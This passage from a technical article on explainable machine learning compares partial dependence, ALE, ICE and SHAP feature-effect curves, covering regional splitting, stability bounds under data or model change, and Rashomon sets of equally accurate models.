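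GRANITE has a corresponding result for explanations that treat interactions the same way but use different masking. Let w be the probability of a combination of masked feature values given the known ones, divided by its overall probability. The conditional and marginal versions of the expected output differ by the average of (w − 1) × the prediction. In the example, x₃ is 1 in 88% of cases where x₄ = 1, compared with 50% overall, so w is 1.76 for x₃ = 1 and 0.24 for x₃ = −1. The difference is ½ × 0.76 × 1 + ½ × (−0.76) × (−1) = 0.76, which is the gap between the conditional effect of 2.76 and the marginal effect of 2. With independent features, w is always 1 and the gap disappears. Splitting on x₃ also removes the gap, because x₃ is then constant within each region.

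The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a sample of about 1,000 rows. For each feature, run the model on every combination of one row's value for that feature with another row's values for the rest.
2. Divide each feature's range into up to 40 bins and treat the edges between them as possible cut points. For each cut point, calculate the disagreement in the two regions it would create.
3. Make the split with the lowest total disagreement, then repeat the search within each region. Stop at a chosen depth, or when a region is too small to divide into two regions of at least 20 rows.
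4. Undo any splits that reduce the disagreement by less than a fixed penalty for each extra region.

With ten features and 1,000 rows, the first step takes 10 million model evaluations. The later steps reuse those predictions.

### Results on the bike-hire data

The GRANITE paper tests the method on bike-hire data with ten features. Herbinger and colleagues chose the regions using training rows and measured the disagreement on test rows, with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of the original disagreement that remained. A depth of 1 allows two regions, 2 allows four, and 3 allows eight.

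| Comparison | Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and PD | Boosted trees | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| ICE and PD | Neural network | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| ICE and PD | Random forest | 30 | 11 | 4 |
| Conditional mean and PD | Boosted trees | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional mean and PD | Neural network | 37 | 15 | 11 |
| Conditional mean and PD | Random forest | 37 | 18 | 16 |

A single split removed at least 70% of the disagreement between ICE and PD for all three models. For the boosted trees, the splits used the working-day feature and the hour. Before the split, the PD curve for the hour mixed the commuting peaks with the weekend pattern. In the regional plots, no feature had much effect early in the morning on working days.

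The disagreement between the conditional mean and PD was harder to remove. To reduce it, GRANITE split the data by hour and temperature. Features are less dependent on each other within these regions, but a feature's effect isn't necessarily more similar from row to row.

More regions also mean more plots. Eight regions and ten features can produce 80 curves. GRANITE acknowledges that its method works best when effects change abruptly and that smooth changes can require many regions. For example, if the model is x₁x₂ and the features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, splitting at x₂ = 0 removes 75% of the variation in the ICE curves for x₁. Splitting the range of x₂ into four equal parts removes 94%. Even after the 75% reduction, the slope in x₁ still ranges from 0 to 1 where x₂ is positive.

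Plotting features together can reduce the number of regions. When GRANITE targeted only interactions among three or more features, it split the bike data by working day and left the joint effect of hour and temperature as a surface in each region. Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, group features instead of splitting the rows. They prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreement that remains. In the opening example, grouping x₁ and x₂ removes all such interactions, but the analyst must then read a surface instead of two curves.

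### What agreement between methods is worth

Some researchers treat agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is reliable. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME with two programs for computing SHAP values, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP. On German credit data, the methods gave similar patterns for features such as loan duration and amount. The paper concludes that this agreement makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one particular technique, though it doesn't prove that the learned relationship is correct or causal. That is fair, but agreement between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP mostly shows that the software works, because both estimate Shapley values.

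Agreement between methods with different targets is more informative, because it means the choice of method matters little for the average curve. But such agreement doesn't rule out a strong interaction, as the flat curves for x₁ showed, so an analyst should also compare the average curve with the ICE curves or with the slopes for individual rows.

Agreement between methods is also not evidence that the model fits the world. Suppose the true outcome is x² and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so PD, ALE, ICE and SHAP all correctly show that the model does not respond to x, even though the outcome does. Any model without interactions produces perfect agreement under marginal masking, however badly it fits. An analyst who chose between models by how well their explanations agreed would therefore choose this poorly fitting line.

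Agreement is weaker evidence when an algorithm has searched for regions that maximise it, because the best of hundreds of possible splits will look good partly by chance. The analyst can check this by keeping the regions fixed and recalculating the disagreement on rows not used to choose them. The bike-hire table uses such rows, so its reductions in disagreement are unlikely to come from chance splits. However, they concern only the explanations of each trained model and do not show that the model learned the right effects.

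Splitting the data also leaves fewer rows for each curve. If a region contains an eighth of the rows and the ICE curves vary as much as before, the standard error of its PD curve is √8, or about 2.8, times as large as the global curve's. But a good split reduces the variation. If only 4% of the variance remains, the regional standard error is 0.57 times the global one. With eight equal regions, the two are equal when 12.5% of the variance remains. This calculation leaves out errors in the model, which may be larger in a region with little training data. ALE needs particular care in small regions because it divides their rows again into intervals.

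## Whether the curve survives a change of data or model

A feature-effect curve describes one model on one set of rows. If a bike-hire company redraws the temperature curve for the same model a year later with new rows, the curve may move because the population has changed. Two analysts who train equally accurate models on the same rows may also get different curves, because the data allow more than one good model.

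### When the background data change

Baniecki and colleagues proved upper limits on how far the curve of a fixed model can move when the population changes. For PD the limit is

|PD(x) − PD′(x)| ≤ 2B × TV(P, P′)

PD′ is the curve for the new population, and B is the largest absolute value the model can predict. P and P′ are the old and new distributions of the other features, Z. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under P and P′. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

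The limit for the conditional-mean curve has the same form, but P and P′ are then the distributions of Z among rows with the feature value x. For ALE the limit is

|ALE(x) − ALE′(x)| ≤ 2L × (x − x₀) × TVmax

L is the model's steepest slope, x₀ is the left end of the curve, and TVmax is the largest distance between the old and new distributions of Z at any single feature value. The limit grows from left to right because ALE adds up slopes from the left. The limit doesn't cover tree models, because their predictions jump and so have no steepest slope.

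These limits are too loose to predict how far a curve will move. For example, the earlier model returns 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Its PD at x₁ = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the range of x₂ changes from (−1, 1) to (−1, 3). The distance between the two distributions is 0.5 and B is 1, so the limit on the change is 1. This limit is uninformative because the PD starts at 0.5 and must stay between 0 and 1, so it can't change by more than 0.5.

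The limits are more useful for showing which changes in the data affect each curve. Suppose the correlation in the worked example, x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, falls from 0.9 to 0 while each feature keeps its own distribution. The centred PD curve stays the same, because it depends only on the distribution of x₂. At x₁ = 2, the ALE curve falls from 3.35 to 2 and the conditional-mean curve from 5.92 to 2. But if the average of x₂ rose by 1, the slope of the PD curve would rise from 1 to 2.

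Interactions matter a great deal, although they don't appear in the formulas. If the model is additive in the feature, new data can change the height of the feature's PD curve but not the shape of its PD or ALE curve. The conditional-mean curve can still change shape.

Baniecki and colleagues also altered the data used to compute effect curves for neural networks on credit repayment, diabetes and an artificial task. On average, PD moved less than the conditional-mean curve. One likely reason is that the conditional mean at x uses only the rows near x. They did not test ALE, and they warn that their estimates of the distances between distributions are prone to error. People can also manipulate effect curves deliberately, so a curve from someone with a stake in the result needs an independent check.

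An analyst who has both the old and the new rows can skip the limits and draw the fixed model's curve on each set. If the curves differ by more than their standard errors explain, the effect depends on the population. Neither curve is wrong, but the old one no longer describes the effect for the model's current users.

### When the model changes

Baniecki and colleagues give matching limits for two models, f and f′, on the same population.

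| Curve | Largest possible difference at x | Inputs at which the models are compared |
|---|---|---|
| PD | max \|f − f′\| | All inputs, including impossible ones |
| Conditional mean | max \|f − f′\| | Inputs in the data's domain |
| ALE | (x − x₀) × max \|∂f/∂x − ∂f′/∂x\| | Inputs in the data's domain |

Two models that make almost the same prediction for every realistic row must have similar conditional-mean curves, but their PD and ALE curves can differ greatly. Suppose x₂ is x₁ plus a little noise, and one model returns x₁ while the other returns x₂. Their predictions are nearly identical on real rows, and both have the same rising conditional-mean curve for x₁. The PD and ALE curves for x₁ rise for the model that uses x₁ and are flat for the model that uses x₂. The conditional-mean curve is the most stable of the three in this example because it can't show which feature a model uses.

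Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that any of the curves will be similar for two models. The limits on how much the curves can differ depend on the largest difference between the models' predictions, and two models with the same average error can still disagree strongly about particular rows.

A curve should sometimes change, such as when the model's weights are scrambled. Baniecki and colleagues added random noise to the weights of neural networks for six datasets, one layer after another, and repeated this 20 times. The PD and conditional-mean curves changed a good deal. In many cases the ALE curves changed much less, even where the noise had reduced the network's accuracy, which the researchers count as a failure of ALE. The failure may be partly due to their estimator, DALE, which uses the model's slope at each row. A classifier with scrambled weights may give most rows a probability close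 to 0 or 1, where the slope is almost zero, and DALE would then miss the jumps in between. Repeating the test with ordinary ALE, which uses differences, would show whether the problem is ALE itself or the DALE estimator.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

A Rashomon set is the collection of models that predict about equally well on the same data. Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

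Two equally accurate models can have clearly different PD curves even without feature dependence or interaction. *Performance is not enough* (Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact example with a single feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The true function rises steeply near zero and flattens towards both ends. The best straight line through zero has a slope of 1.27, and the best single step jumps from −0.73 to 0.73 at zero. Both have a mean squared error of 0.041, and because there is only one feature, each model's PD curve is the model itself.

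Their larger example has three features, each pair with a correlation of 0.9, and the true function sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5). The feature x₃ has no effect. Four models trained on 1,000 noisy rows all had an R² of 0.729 on test data, but their PD curves differed:

| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Rises | Rises less than a third as steeply | Falls slightly |
| Decision tree | Rises, then levels off at both ends | Flat | Flat |
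| Random forest | Rises | Rises about half as much | Rises about half as much |
| Neural network | Rises | Matters about as much as x₁ | Rises in some places and falls in others |

Only the tree correctly ignores x₃, but it also ignores x₂, which does matter. Bootstrap intervals for the curves hardly overlapped, so sampling error can't explain the differences. The models could tie because most of their error was noise that no model could have predicted, so the scores could do little to distinguish good curves from bad ones. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.33, and each model's typical prediction error was 0.354, so each was typically within about 0.12 of the true function. Biecek and colleagues chose the data, settings and random seeds to make the scores match, so the example shows that such disagreement is possible, not that it is common.

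### The Rashomon partial dependence profile

Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, combine the PD curves of a whole set of good models:

1. Train a set of models with H2O AutoML, a program that tries many learning algorithms and settings. Each dataset gets at most six minutes, which was enough for between 2 and 22 models.
2. Keep every model whose error on test data is no more than 5% above the lowest error.
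3. Draw a PD curve for each model kept and average the curves. The average is the Rashomon profile.
4. Draw many random samples of the kept models, with replacement, and average the curves in each sample. At each feature value, the interval contains the middle 95% of these averages.

The interval describes uncertainty about the average curve of such models. It doesn't show the range of the individual curves, and it leaves out the uncertainty that refitting on resampled data would reveal. It also narrows as more models are added. If the curve heights of R models at a given feature value have a standard deviation of s, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × s/√R to either side of the average.

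Cavus and colleagues computed coverage, the share of the best model's PD curve that lies inside the interval, on 35 regression datasets. In six of them only one model qualified, so there was nothing to compare. Coverage was below 70% in 15 of the other 29. It was lowest, at 14%, on data about forest fires, where 21 of 22 models qualified. The best model's predicted burnt area fell slightly as temperature rose, while the average curve went up. Across datasets, coverage tended to be lower where a larger share of the models qualified (rank correlation −0.53), and Cavus and colleagues conclude that a larger share of good models brings more diverse explanations.

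Much of this pattern could come from how the interval is built. With 16 models whose curve heights follow a normal distribution, the interval extends only about 0.49 standard deviations to either side, and an ordinary member of the set falls inside it about 38% of the time. With two or three models, the interval normally runs from the lowest curve to the highest, so it includes the best model's curve. All eight datasets with coverage above 95% had sets of two or three models. Low coverage therefore doesn't show that the best model is unusual, and part of the correlation probably reflects the number of models in each set. Plotting every curve in the set would show more directly how much the choice of model matters.

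Averaging can still improve a curve. In the single-feature example from Biecek and colleagues, the average of the line and the step has a mean squared error of 0.0055, about an eighth of either model's error, because the two models err in opposite directions over most of the range. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, tested averaging on synthetic data with known effects. The Rashomon profile was closer to the true PD curve than the best single model's curve, especially with noisy data or complex interactions.

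The gain depends on the models making different mistakes. If every model has the same bias b, and their other errors are independent with variance v, then the average of R models has a mean squared error of

b² + v/R

Averaging more models reduces only the variance part of the error, v/R. In the simulations by Heiß and colleagues, PD curves from tuned boosted trees with 10,000 rows had a mean squared error of 0.180, of which only 0.004 was variance, so averaging more such models could not have brought the error below about 0.176.

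### Model class and single-row attributions

There is more evidence on attributions for single predictions than on curves. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained three boosted-tree models, a random forest and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, with three random seeds. The study kept the test rows for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total, and computed SHAP values for each model. It then compared each pair of models' feature rankings for the same row, making 93,510 comparisons in total.

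The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree models but only 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35% of all comparisons. The gap between the two averages was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets when each was tested separately. This is better evidence that the gap is reliable than the large number of comparisons, because rows from the same dataset share the same models. Thackshanaramana concludes that the model class determines the explanation.

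That models of different classes often rank features differently is well supported, but several details weaken the claim that class alone is responsible:

- "The same prediction" means the same class label. A model that gives a probability of 51% and one that gives 99% count as agreeing, although their SHAP values have different totals to divide.
- The study used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so the software changed along with the model class. When it used LIME for every model on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's local linear fits, but the change of software could also have contributed.
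- In a controlled comparison, two XGBoost models with different seeds agreed perfectly, with a correlation of exactly 1. XGBoost does no random sampling in its default settings, which the study used, so the two models were probably identical.
- Two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, barely higher than the 0.51 between a neural network and a model of another class. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the account.

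The study also includes a theorem that, with unlimited data, the gap persists if the true function has interactions and vanishes if it has none. The second part can't be right in general, because a linear model misses curved effects such as x² even when there are no interactions.

Rank correlations are a poor measure of the distance between curves. Suppose one model gives four features attributions of 0.30, 0.29, 0.02 and 0.01, and another gives 0.29, 0.30, 0.01 and 0.02. No attribution differs by more than 0.01, but the rank correlation is only 0.6. Averaging attributions into a SHAP curve can also cancel differences between rows. The 93,510 comparisons are therefore a reason to draw curves from more than one class of model, but they don't show how much those curves will differ.

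Two other studies measured the overall importance of features, which is not a curve either. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) searched for near-best models across several model classes at once and found that importance varied substantially between classes. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared sets of good models from two automated programs, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. H2O's sets consisted mostly of boosted trees, yet the features that mattered differed more from model to model than in AutoGluon's more varied sets. Measurement may explain part of this, because importance was computed from the weights for H2O's neural networks but by permutation for all of AutoGluon's models. Still, the program that builds a Rashomon set can affect how much explanations vary within it, and Cavus and colleagues used only H2O.

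### Stability as evidence

Stability counts in a curve's favour only if the curve has also passed a check against the model's behaviour. A method that drew the same flat line for every feature of every model would pass any stability test, because the line would never change with the data or the model, but it would contain no information. The maximum sensitivity score has the same weakness for explanations of single predictions.

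Agreement between models can come from a shared bias as well as a real effect. Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, trained 100 random forests on bootstrap samples of 34,646 responses to a mental-health questionnaire. They treat the forests as a Rashomon set and regard an effect consistent across all of them as "strong evidence" of a real trend. They found, for example, that predicted risk peaks in the early morning.

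All 100 forests used the same algorithm and were trained on data from the same respondents, whom a university laboratory had recruited through its Instagram and Facebook pages. If anxious people sleep badly and so answer questionnaires at four in the morning, every forest will show the peak, even if the hour has no effect on anyone's anxiety. Consistency across the forests makes it unlikely that resampling produced the peak by chance, but it can't rule out the sleep explanation. Adding a spline model and a neural network would test whether the peak depends on the algorithm, but the way the laboratory recruited people would still affect all the models.

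Disagreement between models is more informative for someone who wants to learn about the world. If good models give different curves for x₁, and the differences exceed their sampling errors, the data and the accuracy score aren't enough to determine what x₁ does. In the example with two nearly equal features, a researcher couldn't tell from accuracy on such rows whether the outcome depends on x₁ or x₂. They would need rows in which the two features differ, or outside knowledge about how the features work.

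For an auditor, the same disagreement doesn't make the explanation wrong. Suppose a lender has deployed the model that returns x₁. Its PD curve for x₁ is a rising line, which is correct no matter how many equally accurate models have flat ones. Averaging it with the flat curve of the model that returns x₂ would halve the slope and describe neither model. The other models matter when the lender is choosing which one to deploy, but they are not evidence about what the deployed model does.
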